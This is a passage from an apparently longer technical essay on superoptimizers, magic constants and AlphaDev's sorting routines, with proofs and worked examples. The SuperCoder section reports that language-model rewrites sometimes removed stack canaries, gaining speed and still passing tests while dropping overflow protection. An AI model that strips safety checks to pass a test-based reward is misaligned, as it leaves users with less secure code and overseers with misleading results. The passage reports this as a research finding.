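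4. Performance explained: mostly. One multiplication replaces four, and gcc's conditional jump disappears. The small lead over the handwritten code has no published reason.

Schkufza and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the routine is truly optimal. The search can't establish this because it tested only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Even counting only one form of each of roughly 400 operations, there are about 4 × 10^28 programs of 11 instructions. STOKE's developers no longer actively work on the code.

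### Souper and Alive2: rewrites for a compiler

A compiler can't spend half an hour on every routine, but it can apply rewrites that someone found earlier. These are called peephole optimizations, because each involves only a few instructions. InstCombine, the part of LLVM that does most of this, has over 50,000 lines of C++ (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*). In a 2011 test campaign, LLVM's peephole optimizer was the compiler's buggiest component.

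Souper is a superoptimizer that looks for rewrites LLVM lacks. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), it picks an instruction that produces an integer, collects the instructions that feed into it, and generates up to several hundred possible replacements. The solver checks each one, and Souper keeps the valid ones with a shorter estimated running time. *Souper* (2017), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that LLVM developers implemented some of the results by hand and that developers of Microsoft's C++ compiler also found its suggestions useful. According to *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018), after compiling LLVM's own 3.5 million lines, Souper had a 149 MB cache, far more than anyone would read.

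Alive2 checks rewrites but does not search for them. A developer gives it the code before and after a rewrite. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes two possible outcomes, a proof or a set of inputs on which the rewrite fails. Alive2 checks refinement, a weaker condition than equivalence. The new code must match the old wherever the old code has a defined result, but elsewhere it may differ within limits.

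For example, C leaves overflow of ordinary signed integers undefined, so a compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with "true". With 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, the comparison would be false at x = 2,147,483,647, so a check for strict equivalence would reject a rewrite that C allows.

Every such proof depends on a precise description of what LLVM's instructions mean. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports 47 new bugs found by running the tool over LLVM's test suite. Its developers also discussed ambiguities and errors in the instruction definitions with LLVM developers, and had to correct the language reference. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* warned that changing these definitions would make some existing rewrites invalid. After such a change, someone has to run the proofs again, and the solver's earlier failure to find a counterexample doesn't help them repair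 a rule that now fails.

### From one rewrite to a rule

Each of Souper's rewrites applies to one exact piece of code. A typical one replaces (y − 42) × 2048 with (y − 42) << 11, where << shifts left, but only for 64-bit numbers and only when y is not 0. The 42 and the condition on y come from the program in which Souper found the rewrite, and the replacement would be correct without them.

Mukherjee and Regehr (2024), in *Hydra*, built a tool that turns such a rewrite into a general rule. For this example, it goes through these steps:

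- It replaces y − 42 with a new variable z and drops the condition on y. Alive2 confirms that the rewrite still holds.
- It shrinks the problem to 4-bit numbers, z × 2 to z << 1, so that the solver runs faster.
- It replaces the numbers with symbols, z × C to z << D, which is wrong for most C and D.
- It searches for a formula for D and finds log₂(C).
- It searches for a precondition and finds that C must be a power of two.
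- It proves that the rule holds at every width.

If C is a power of two, z × C equals z << log₂(C). A compiler that tested for a power of two by checking only that C AND (C−1) is zero would wrongly accept C = 0, which has no logarithm.

Hydra generalized 75% of the one-off rewrites it took from LLVM's issue tracker. General rules also apply far more often. In a standard set of benchmark programs, Souper's ten most-used rules applied 18,695 times, while the ten most-used after generalization by Hydra applied 442,860 times.

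A general rule explains part of what a one-off rewrite does not. It separates the details that matter from the accidental ones, and its precondition states when the rewrite works. Someone who has seen only 2048 and 11 might guess the pattern, but this is harder with larger constants. Liao and colleagues give a rewrite of ((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 to (x AND 94) XOR 53. The general rule gives the last constant as (173 AND 94) XOR 57, which is 12 XOR 57 = 53. This works because AND distributes over XOR, much as multiplication distributes over addition. A reader who knows that law can derive this formula and similar ones. Hydra can find such a formula without the law, because it searches for expressions that pass the check.

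A proved precondition can even mislead readers. Liao and colleagues point out that when a constant happens to equal a variable's width, such as 32 in 32-bit code, Hydra treats the constant as the width. The resulting rule is correct but too narrow, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the width matters.

### Language models as superoptimizers

Several newer systems add a learned model to this process, and their guarantees depend on the steps that follow it. *PrediPrune* uses machine learning to discard unpromising candidates before Souper's solver has to check them. A wrong prediction can discard a good rewrite, but the solver still has to prove any candidate that remains. The output is still a proved rewrite with no explanation of why it works.

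Liao and colleagues use a language model to generalize rewrites, as Hydra does without one. Their system, LPG, has the model propose a more general rule, checks the rule with Alive2, estimates its speed with a processor simulation and returns any failure to the model for another attempt. LPG generalized 90 of 102 rewrites. Of the 81 that involve only integers, it generalized 74 and Hydra 35. LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 cases and Hydra's in two. Liao and colleagues took 62 of the 102 rewrites from LLVM reports filed after the models' training data ends, to limit the chance that the answers were in that data.

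An LLVM maintainer had written of the rewrite in one of those reports, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." The code negates a number V between 0 and 63 as a 64-bit number, then ORs the result with a copy of itself shifted right by 8 places. This gives all ones unless V is 0. LPG's rule allows any range of the form 0 to 2^k − 1 and any shift from k to W − k places, where W is the width. Here k is 6, so any shift from 6 to 58 works. The maintainer agreed that the rule was correct and general.

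A reader can work out the reason from those limits. If V is not 0, then −V has ones in every position from k upwards, so only the lowest k positions are in doubt, and the shifted copy has to fill them. Shifting by fewer than k places can leave a gap at the bottom, and shifting by more than W − k places moves the ones too far down, which can leave a gap just below position k. The solver proved the rule and the model proposed limits that contain the explanation, but LPG outputs the rule without this argument.

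Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, gave language models C programs with the assembly code that gcc `-O3` produced for them, and asked for faster assembly. The gcc code averaged 130 lines and often contained loops. Existing equivalence checkers cannot handle such code, so a rewrite counted as correct, without proof, if it passed the tests. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the speedup if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

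The trained model, SuperCoder, passed all the tests on 95.0% of 200 programs, up from 61.4% before training. Its average speedup was 1.46x, counting failed or slower rewrites as 1x because the user can fall back on gcc's version. The best of the 22 other models, Claude Opus 4, passed all the tests on 51.5% of the programs and averaged a 1.43x speedup. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

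The tests ran 96.2% of the lines in the programs, but tests can run every line and still miss an error. For example, any input runs every line of the three-instruction check for powers of two, and only 0 exposes its error. The expected answers came from running the original C programs, many of which were not accepted solutions to the problems they were written for, so the tests show only agreement with those programs.

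Wei and colleagues also looked into why the rewrites were faster. They took the best of Claude Opus 4's eight attempts at each program and, using language models and human checking, sorted the changes into nine types, such as restructured loops and fewer branches. Another type was the removal of stack canaries, values that a compiler places in memory so that the program can detect when data has overflowed its space and stop. Ordinary tests don't cause overflows, so a program without canaries still passes them and does less work. Most rewrites combined several changes, and Wei and colleagues found it difficult to isolate automatically which ones had produced the speedup.

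## Magic constants for division and for the inverse square root

A single number can make a short program hard to understand. A magic constant is a number that looks arbitrary but that the program depends on, like the 55,536 in Massalin's digit converter, which is 65,536 − 10,000. Compilers calculate their constants for division from a theorem. Chess programs find theirs by drawing random numbers until one passes a test. The constant 0x5f3759df (the 0x marks base 16) comes from a well-known routine for inverse square roots. Theory accounts for its first few digits but only partly for the rest.

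### Dividing by multiplying

Processors divide more slowly than they multiply. On AMD's recent Zen 5 chips, a division takes 11 to 19 cycles and a multiplication takes 3, according to *Converting an Integer to a Decimal String in Under Two Nanoseconds* (2026). Compilers therefore replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication and a shift. To divide a 32-bit number by 3, the compiled code can multiply it by 2,863,311,531 and shift the 64-bit product right by 33 places.

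To divide an 8-bit number (0 to 255) by 3, a program can multiply it by 171 and shift the product right by nine places. The shift divides by 512 and drops the fraction, so together the two steps multiply by 171/512, or about 0.33398. For 100, the product is 17,100, and 17,100/512 is about 33.4, which becomes 33.

Because 171/512 is slightly more than 1/3, the result before rounding is always a little too high. The code is right only if the excess never carries the result up to the next whole number. Granlund and Montgomery (1994), in *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication*, gave a condition that guarantees this. Let n be any number of N bits and d the divisor. If the whole numbers m and s satisfy

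2^(N+s) ≤ m·d ≤ 2^(N+s) + 2^s

then n/d rounded down equals m·n/2^(N+s) rounded down, for every n from 0 to 2^N − 1.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let k = m·d − 2^(N+s). By the condition, k lies between 0 and 2^s.
2. Write n = q·d + r, where q is the right answer and the remainder r is at most d − 1.
3. Then m·n/2^(N+s) = q + r/d + (k/2^s)·(n/2^N)·(1/d).
4. Since k/2^s is at most 1 and n/2^N is less than 1, the last term is less than 1/d. The term r/d is at most (d − 1)/d. The total is therefore at least q and less than q + 1, so it rounds down to q.

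The exact quotient is always at least 1/d below the next whole number, and the condition keeps the excess smaller than that gap. For the 8-bit division by 3, N is 8 and s is 1, so m·d has to lie between 512 and 514. Since 171 × 3 = 513, the code is correct for all 256 inputs.

### A constant that fails late

The same recipe for dividing by 7 suggests m = 147 with a shift of 10, because 1,024/7 is 146.3. Here m·d is 1,029, and the condition allows only 1,024 to 1,028. The code still works for a long time:

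| n | 147 × n | divided by 1,024 | result | n/7 rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 882 | 0.861 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14,700 | 14.355 | 14 | 14 |
| 208 | 30,576 | 29.859 | 29 | 29 |
| 209 | 30,723 | 30.003 | 30 | 29 |

The first error comes at n = 209, so testing every number from 0 to 200 would not reveal it. Seven inputs fail: 209, 216, 223 and so on up to 251. Each leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, which puts the exact quotient as close as possible to the next whole number. A constant that is too small fails much sooner. With 170 in place of 171, the division by 3 goes wrong at n = 3, because 510/512 rounds down to 0.

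The 32-bit version of the bad constant is 2,454,267,027 with a shift of 34. Its first error comes at n = 3,435,973,841, and from there it fails on every seventh number, or about 1 in 35 of all inputs. A few hundred random inputs would almost certainly find the fault, but tests with only everyday quantities would never find it. The power-of-two test fails only at zero, so random inputs would almost certainly miss its fault, while tests with everyday quantities would be more likely to catch it.

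The bad constant can still be used to divide by 14. Granlund and Montgomery first shift n right one place, which halves it, and then divide by 7 using the same 2,454,267,027 and the shift of 34. The constant is correct as long as its input is below the first failure, and the extra shift guarantees this precondition by keeping a 32-bit input below 2,147,483,648, well short of that failure. In 8 bits the halved number is at most 127, so 147 is also safe.

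Signed division needs one more adjustment, because C rounds −7/3 toward zero, to −2, while a shift rounds down, to −3. Granlund and Montgomery therefore add 1 to the result whenever n is negative. In 8 bits, with m = 86 and a shift of 8, −7 × 86 is −602, which shifts to −3 and becomes −2 after adding 1. The product m·d must now be strictly greater than the power of two, or negative multiples of d would give the wrong result. For n = −6 the product is −516, just below −512, so it shifts to −3, and adding 1 gives the correct −2. A product of exactly −512 would shift to −2, and adding 1 would give −1.

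### Constants that are one bit too long

A compiler can always find an m that meets the condition. The range from 2^(N+s) to 2^(N+s) + 2^s contains 2^s + 1 consecutive numbers, so when 2^s + 1 is at least d, one of them is a multiple of d. Before the theorem, compilers used multiplication for only some divisions. Granlund and Montgomery found that IBM's RS/6000 compilers used it for signed division by 3, 5, 7, 9, 25 and 125, but for no other odd divisor below 256 and never for unsigned division.

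The m that a compiler finds may not fit in a register. For dividing 8-bit numbers by 7, the first s that works is 3. The range is then 2,048 to 2,056, which contains 2,051 = 7 × 293. The number 293 needs nine bits. Granlund and Montgomery split it into 256 + 37, so that only 37 has to be multiplied:

- y is 37 × n, shifted right eight places. For n = 251, y = 36.
- The next step should halve n + y, but 251 + 36 = 287 doesn't fit in eight bits. The code computes (n − y)/2 + y instead, which is 107 + 36 = 143, the same as 287/2 rounded down.
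- A final shift of two places gives 35, which is 251/7 rounded down.

Dividing a 32-bit number by 7 in the same way needs a 33-bit constant. Mitsunari and Hoshino (2026), in *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets*, checked every divisor below 2^31 and found that about 23% need a 33-bit constant. In March 2026, GCC, Clang, and Microsoft's and Apple's compilers still produced the longer instruction sequence for these divisors, even for processors with 64-bit registers, which can hold a 33-bit constant.

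Mitsunari and Hoshino shift the constant left before multiplying, so that the quotient is exactly the upper half of the 128-bit product, which the processor already keeps in its own register. This avoids a separate shift of the full product, which on Intel chips takes as long as another multiplication. The 8-bit equivalent replaces 293 with 293 × 32 = 9,376 and keeps the upper half of a 32-bit product. For n = 251, that is 2,353,376/65,536, which rounds down to 35.

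In a loop that divides by 7, 19 and 107 a billion times, the new code ran 1.67 times as fast on an Intel Xeon and 1.98 times as fast on an Apple M4. LLVM has adopted the change. The old sequence was correct and had been fully explained since 1994, but the explanation for its performance depended on 32-bit registers and stopped applying when registers became wider.

The 1994 gains depended on the machine too. Granlund and Montgomery timed a routine that converts a number to decimal digits, with and without divisions. On seven processors, the version without divisions was between 1.2 and 4.6 times as fast. On an eighth, DEC's Alpha, it was 12 times as fast, but they called that result artificial because the Alpha has no division instruction. Most programs in a standard set of integer benchmarks barely changed in speed because they seldom divide.

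Every constant that meets the 1994 condition is correct, but so are some that don't. Mitsunari and Hoshino state a sharper condition. Let e be m·d − 2^(N+s), and let t be the largest N-bit number that leaves a remainder of d − 1. The constant is correct if e·t is less than 2^(N+s). For dividing 8-bit numbers by 47, take m = 175 and a total shift of N + s = 13. Then m·d is 8,225, one more than the 1994 condition allows. But e is 33 and t is 234, and 33 × 234 = 7,722 is less than 8,192, so 175 works for every input. A program that relied on the 1994 condition would reject 175 and use 349, which needs nine bits. Someone who found 175 by testing every input would know that it worked but could not use the 1994 theorem to explain why.

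### Division with nothing left over

C programs often divide when the remainder is certain to be zero. For example, they find how many places apart two items in a table are by subtracting the items' addresses and dividing by the size of an item. GCC uses a different kind of constant for these divisions, which can mislead a reader because it may be the same number as the constant for ordinary division.

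In 8-bit arithmetic, multiplying by 171 and keeping only the lowest eight bits of the product undoes a multiplication by 3, because 3 × 171 = 513 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 256. This method divides by 3 correctly only when the number is a multiple of 3. For n = 21, the product is 3,591, whose lowest eight bits equal 7, but for n = 22 they equal 178, which is not the quotient. Code that keeps the high bits of the product instead can divide every 8-bit number by 3.

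A program can test whether an eight-bit number n is divisible by 3 by multiplying it by 171, keeping the low eight bits and checking that the result is at most 85. The 86 multiples of 3 from 0 to 255 give the results 0 to 85. Different inputs always give different results, so every other number gives a result above 85. Granlund and Montgomery give this test for any divisor.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a case from xv6, a small teaching operating system whose table of running programs has 360-byte entries. To divide the difference between two addresses by 360, GCC shifts it right three places, which divides by 8, and then multiplies by 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5, which divides by 45. The difference has to be a multiple of 360. The compiler can infer this from the C source, but the two instructions don't show it. The verification project, which used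 AI agents, covers the machine code, so its proof had to establish both this fact and the effect of the constant.

### The inverse square root

Graphics programs constantly need 1/√x, for instance to shrink an arrow to length 1 without changing its direction. An arrow that goes 3 across and 4 up has length √25, so both numbers must be multiplied by 1/√25 = 0.2. In 2005 id Software released the source code of the game *Quake III Arena*, which computes 1/√x approximately, with no division and no square root. This version follows Lomont, in *Fast Inverse Square Root*, who found the code on a programming forum:

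```
float InvSqrt(float x) {
    float xhalf = 0.5f * x;
    int i = *(int*)&x;
    i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
    x = *(float*)&i;
    x = x * (1.5f - xhalf * x * x);
    return x;
}
```

The third line treats the 32 bits that store x as a whole number, without converting the value. The fourth halves that number by shifting it right one place, then subtracts the result from the constant. The fifth treats the resulting bits as a floating-point number again, which gives a fair guess at 1/√x. The sixth improves the guess.

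The trick depends on how computers store fractional numbers. A positive number x is (1 + f) × 2^e, where f is at least 0 and less than 1. Of the 32 bits, the first is 0 because x is positive, the next eight hold e + 127, and the last 23 hold f. The bits, read as a whole number, therefore have the value I(x) = 2^23 × (e + 127 + f).

The base-2 logarithm of x is e + log2(1 + f). For f between 0 and 1, log2(1 + f) is close to f itself. It equals f at both ends and exceeds it by at most 0.086 in between, so log2(1 + f) ≈ f + σ for some small constant σ. Apart from a scale factor and an offset, then, the whole number I(x) is nearly the logarithm of x. Day (2023), in *Generalising the Fast Reciprocal Square Root Algorithm*, calls this the pseudolog. *Fast Inverse SquareRoot* derives the fourth line of the code from it in a few steps:

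1. For any positive x, log2 x ≈ I(x)/2^23 − 127 + σ.
2. For y = 1/√x, log2 y = −½ × log2 x.
3. Using the first line for both x and y gives I(y)/2^23 − 127 + σ ≈ −½ × (I(x)/2^23 − 127 + σ).
4. Solving for I(y) gives I(y) ≈ 3/2 × 2^23 × (127 − σ) − ½ × I(x).

The first part of the last formula is the magic constant, and the second part is the shift. Setting σ to 0.043, halfway between the smallest and largest gaps, gives 0x5f37bcb6. The constant in the game corresponds to σ ≈ 0.045.

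The sixth line is one step of Newton's method, a standard way to improve a guess at the solution of an equation. Applied to 1/y² − x = 0, it replaces the guess y with y × (3 − x·y²)/2. With x = 4, where the right answer is 0.5, the routine does this:

| Step | Bits in base 16 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 40800000 | 4 |
| shift right one place | 20400000 | |
| subtract from the constant | 3ef759df | 0.4831 |
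| one Newton step | | 0.4992 |

The error falls from 3.4% to 0.17%. Lomont's timings put the routine at about four times the speed of calculating 1/√x directly.

The code is valid only when x is positive and not extremely small, but nothing in it shows this. For x = 0 the routine returns about 2 × 10^19, although 1/√0 has no finite value. Day points out that the logarithm argument also fails for positive numbers below about 10^−38, which computers store in a different format.

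### Which constant is best

Lomont set out in 2003 to replace the game's constant with a better one. He worked out the error of the first guess as a function of the constant, using nine formulas for the places where the error could be largest, and minimized the worst case. The answer was 0x5f37642f. When he ran the whole routine on every floating-point number, this constant gave the best first guess, as it should, but the worst answer after the Newton step. He then tried the constants on either side of the original one by one and arrived at 0x5f375a86. The largest errors were:

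| Constant | Origin | First guess | After one Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x5f3759df | the game's code | 3.43756% | 0.175228% |
| 0x5f37642f | derived for the first guess | 3.42128% | 0.177585% |
| 0x5f375a86 | found by search | 3.43652% | 0.175124% |

Lomont could not explain why the better guess led to the worse result. Moroz, Walczyk and colleagues explained it in *Fast calculation of inverse square root with the use of magic constant* (2016). If the guess is too high by a relative error δ (negative if it is too low), the error after a Newton step is −½ × δ² × (3 + δ). Because of the factor 3 + δ, an overestimate leaves a slightly larger error than an underestimate of the same size. With 0x5f37642f, the first guess is off by at most 3.421% in either direction. After the step, the worst overestimate leaves an error of 0.1776% and the worst underestimate leaves 0.1736%.

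The best constant for the finished routine must therefore make the first guess a little low. Moroz and colleagues solved for the constant that makes the two errors equal after the step, which happens when the first guess is at most 3.398% too high and 3.437% too low. The solution is 0x5f375a86, the number Lomont had found by trial. They also showed that multiplying x by 4 halves both the answer and the guess, so the pattern of errors between 1 and 4 repeats across the whole range. Lomont's run over every number had established that the constant was best on his machine, and the formula shows that it is best because it makes the two errors equal.

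The derivation also works for other number formats and other powers. Lomont applied his formula to 64-bit numbers, which have a longer fraction and a different exponent offset, and got the best constant for the first guess, 0x5fe6ec85e7de30da, without a search. Day extended the method to powers such as the inverse cube root, which needs a third of I(x) instead of half. A compiler turns that division by 3 into a multiplication by another magic constant.

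The best constant depends on how error is measured. Moroz and colleagues used relative error for the results above. When they minimized absolute error for inputs between 1 and 4, they got 0x5f3863f7 for the first guess, 0x5f37e75a after one Newton step and 0x5f37add5 after two. *Improving the accuracy of the fast inverse square root algorithm* (2018) makes the general point that the best constant can depend on how many Newton steps follow.

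Lomont's search also changed only one number, although the Newton step contains two more, 1.5 and 0.5. Since −½ × δ² × (3 + δ) is never positive, the routine always errs on the low side, and raising its results slightly reduces the largest error. Day recounts that Pizer tuned all three numbers together in 2008 and cut the largest error to 0.0653%, a 2.7-fold improvement, without slowing the routine. Lomont's constant had reduced the game's largest error by less than a thousandth of its value.

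The reason the constant must start with 5f37 is known, but the origin of its remaining digits, 59df, is unclear. Day cites an investigation by Sommefeldt that credits the routine to Greg Walsh and Cleve Moler, who had learned the bit manipulation from an unpublished 1986 paper by William Kahan and K. C. Ng. Moroz and colleagues write that the constant "was guessed", but give no evidence. The constant is about 1.6 billion and only 167 below the best value, so whoever chose it probably tested candidates or calculated with some care.

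### Multipliers for chess

Chess programs use magic constants that have no formula behind them. Millions of times a second, a program must work out which squares a rook or bishop can reach before another piece blocks it. Following each line square by square is too slow, so programs store the answers in a table beforehand. *Magical Bitboards and How to Find Them* (Analog Hors, 2022) explains how programs look up these answers.

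The program represents the occupied squares as a 64-bit number with one bit per square. For a rook in the corner a1, only 12 squares matter, a2 to a7 and b1 to g1. (A piece on a8 or h1 blocks nothing, because there is no square behind it.) The pieces on those 12 squares can be arranged in 2^12 = 4,096 ways, a reasonable size for a table. But the 12 bits lie scattered across the 64, and the program has to gather them into a compact number that gives the position in the table. It does this with four operations:

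1. Clear every bit except the 12 relevant ones.
2. Multiply by the magic constant for this square, keeping 64 bits.
3. Shift right so that only the top 12 bits remain.
4. Use the result as the position in the table.

A miniature version shows how a multiplication can gather bits. Take an 8-bit board on which only bits 1 and 4 matter, counting from 0 on the right, and multiply by 40. Since 40 = 32 + 8, this adds together one copy of the number shifted left five places and another shifted left three places. The first copy moves bit 1 to position 6, and the second moves bit 4 to position 7:

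| Occupied | Number | × 40, lowest 8 bits | Top two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 00000000 | 00 |
| bit 1 | 2 | 01010000 | 01 |
| bit 4 | 16 | 10000000 | 10 |
| both | 18 | 11010000 | 11 |

You can find 40 by reasoning, but with 12 bits, each copy also puts bits where they are not wanted, and carries spread the effects further, so programmers search instead. Analog Hors's program makes each candidate by combining three random 64-bit numbers with AND, which leaves an average of 8 ones out of 64, because multipliers with few 1-bits work better. It then runs all 4,096 arrangements through the four steps and compares each with the answer from the slow method. If two arrangements with different answers land on the same place, it rejects the candidate and makes another.

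Two arrangements of pieces can share a table entry if they leave the rook the same moves. If a piece stands on a3, a rook on a1 can go no further up the board, whether or not a5 is also occupied. The corner rook has seven possible ranges in each of its two directions, so the 4,096 arrangements produce only 49 different sets of moves. This gives the search for constants a lot of freedom. *Move-Finding, The Engine Way* notes that the chess program Stockfish generates a new set of constants each time it starts.

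The finished constant is known to be correct because the program has tried every input it can receive, which is impossible for the multiplier of a general hash function, since nobody can list all the data it will be used on. But the check doesn't explain why this constant works and its neighbour fails, which matters when someone wants a better one. Some squares have constants that need fewer index bits, and so a smaller table, but these are hard to find. In *Looking for dense magics*, a forum thread begun by lucasart, jeffreyan11 described searching with a random number generator biased toward promising candidates. He took a second or two per square to find constants where others had already succeeded. He found none for the remaining squares and concluded that none existed, but his search could not prove that. Each square has 2^64 candidates, too many to try, and programmers have no theorem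 like Granlund and Montgomery's to determine when to stop. The Chess Programming Wiki also warns that a constant found by trial and error may not be the best one possible.

### The four questions for magic constants

The answers differ for the three kinds of constant, although all the programs are about equally easy to read:

| | Division | 0x5f3759df | Chess multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | yes, for a reader who knows that the code reinterprets the bits and doesn't convert the value | yes |
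| Checked | proved for every N-bit input | run on every floating-point number, with a largest error of 0.1752% | run on every arrangement of the relevant squares |
| Correctness explained | yes, and exact division requires a remainder of zero | yes for the method, if x is positive and not extremely small, but only in part for the exact digits | yes for the method, no for the number |
| Performance explained | yes, as long as multiplication is much cheaper than division | yes, for processors without a fast instruction for the job | yes, as a multiplication and a table lookup replace a walk along each line |

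Newer hardware has reduced the need for two of these kinds of magic constant. Many x86 processors now have an instruction, PEXT, that gathers chosen bits directly, so the chess multipliers are unnecessary. x86 also has an instruction that approximates the inverse square root with an error of at most 1.5 × 2^−12, or 0.037%, according to Algorithmica's *Fast Inverse Square Root*. That is about a fifth of the error of the game's routine.

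## AlphaDev's sorting routines in the C++ library

The usual methods for sorting a long list keep splitting it, and when a part has only a few items left, they pass it to a small routine written for exactly that length. In 2022 LLVM's developers replaced the routines for three, four and five items in libc++, their version of the C++ standard library. The new code came from AlphaDev, a reinforcement-learning program built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Like the chess multipliers, AlphaDev's routines passed a check that covers every possible input. In this case people also worked out that the code is correct because of a condition that earlier instructions establish.

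### Sorting networks

A comparator takes two places in a list and puts the smaller value in the first and the larger in the second. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that sorts every input of a given length. Five comparators are enough for four items:

| Comparator on places | List |
|---|---|
| start | 3 1 4 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 1 4 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 1 4 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 3 4 2 |
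| 3 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 |

The first two comparators put the smaller value of each pair in places 1 and 2 and the larger in places 3 and 4. The next two therefore bring the smallest value to place 1 and the largest to place 4. Only the values in places 2 and 3 can still be out of order, and the last comparator puts them in order.

On x86 processors a comparator takes four instructions. One copies a value to a spare register, one compares, and two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the flags meet a condition. A program must also load each item from memory and store it again, so sorting n items with c comparators takes 2n + 4c instructions. Three items need three comparators and 18 instructions, four items need five comparators and 28 instructions, and five items need nine comparators and 46 instructions. These are the lengths of the human benchmarks that AlphaDev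 had to beat.

### Writing a program as a game

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues treat programming as a single-player game. Each move appends one instruction to the program. The game then runs the unfinished program on test inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. The reward depends on how correct the output is and on either the program's length or its measured running time.

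The learning method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go. A neural network takes in the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory, and outputs promising next instructions and an estimate of the final reward. A tree search uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, and the results of finished games train the network further. As in Massalin's superoptimizer, pruning rules remove wasteful choices, such as two comparisons in a row.

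Running times are hard to measure because other activity on a machine disturbs them. The researchers timed each program on 10,000 random inputs, repeated this across many machines and took the fifth percentile, assuming that most disturbances only make a run slower. Part of the network learned to predict running time, so the search needed real measurements for fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took at most two days.

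The sorting programs only copy and compare items, so only the relative order of the items matters, including ties. The programs treat 10, 20, 30 exactly as they treat 1, 2, 3. Three items can come in 13 different orders, four in 75 and five in 541. A program that correctly sorts every order of a given number of items is correct for every input of that length.

The number of tests needed grows quickly, to 4,683 for six items and 47,293 for seven. By the zero-one principle, an ordinary sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list, so a network for six items needs only 64 tests. Mankowitz and colleagues found that the principle fails for assembly programs, because a conditional move, unlike a comparator, can act on values other than the two just compared. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 four-item lists of zeros and ones but not 4, 3, 2, 1. They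 proved that the principle holds again if the values in every conditional move lie within the range of the two values last compared, and used this to search for routines for up to eight items.

The researchers checked AlphaDev's code less rigorously outside sorting. AlphaDev also wrote a decoder for the compact format in which Google's Protocol Buffers store whole numbers, and the researchers tested it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases. The decoder ran about three times as fast as the human version.

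For sorting, the shortest programs had these lengths:

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

A variant of AlphaDev also saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

### The swap move

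The missing instruction in the three-item routine comes from what Mankowitz and colleagues call the AlphaDev swap move. Call the items A, B and C. The standard network first compares B with C, then A with C, and finally A with B. Taken together, the last two comparators do the following:

| Place | Standard network | Swap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| 2 | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
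| 3 | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

The first comparator has already ensured that B ≤ C, so min(A, B, C) equals min(A, B).

The shortcut is wrong without that first comparator. For the input 3, 2, 1, the formulas in the last column give 2, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3.

The instructions show how this saves a line. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, wrote out the whole routine and marked the deleted instruction. Let lo and hi be the smaller and larger of B and C. Before the last comparator, rax holds lo, rcx still holds A, and rdx holds min(A, hi). The standard version then runs:

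1. `mov rdx, rcx` copies min(A, hi) to rcx.
2. `cmp rax, rdx` compares min(A, hi) with lo.
3. `cmovge rax, rcx` puts lo in rcx if min(A, hi) ≥ lo.
4. `cmovl rax, rdx` puts lo in rdx if min(A, hi) < lo.

At the end, rcx holds the smallest item and rdx the middle one. AlphaDev's version omits the first line, a copy that never affects the result. If A ≤ hi, then min(A, hi) is A, which rcx already holds. If A > hi, then min(A, hi) is hi, which is at least lo, so the third line overwrites rcx anyway.

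Without the copy, the third line must check for ≥ rather than >. With the copy in place, > would also work, because in a tie rcx already holds the right value. Without it, > turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The faulty program would still sort all six orders of three different numbers, so only a test with ties would reveal the error. AlphaDev's 13 test orders include ties.

Justine also translated the fragment that DeepMind published for the swap move and ran it by itself on 3, 1, 2. It returned 2, 1, 3. She concluded that the fragment was only a building block and needed a comparator in front of it. That is true, but it does not explain her result, because the 1 and 2 in her input are already in order. The operand order is a more likely cause. In the assembly notation she used, a "greater" move after `cmp P, R` takes effect if R is greater than P. Mankowitz and colleagues define their compare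 instruction the other way round. Her translation therefore needs its second and third items in descending order, and for 3, 2, 1 it does return 1, 2, 3.

### The copy move

The copy move applies the same idea to four items. It replaces three comparators in the network for eight items, which work on A and D, then A and C, then A and B:

| Place | Standard network | Copy move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(A, B, C, D) | min(A, B, C, D) |
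| 2 | max(B, min(A, C, D)) | max(B, min(A, C)) |
| 3 | max(C, min(A, D)) | max(C, min(A, D)) |
| 4 | max(A, D) | max(A, D) |

When D ≥ min(A, C), min(A, C, D) equals min(A, C), so the program needs one instruction fewer. Mankowitz and colleagues state that the earlier part of the eight-item network guarantees this condition, but they do not give the argument.

The inputs A = 3, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 2 break the condition. The standard comparators produce 1, 2, 5, 3, which the rest of the network then sorts. The copy move produces 1, 3, 5, 3, and no later comparator can recover the missing 2.

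A reader cannot tell whether the swap move or the copy move is correct from its code alone. The swap move is correct because of a comparator a few lines earlier, and the copy move because of the combined effect of the earlier comparators in a longer program.

### Lists of up to four items

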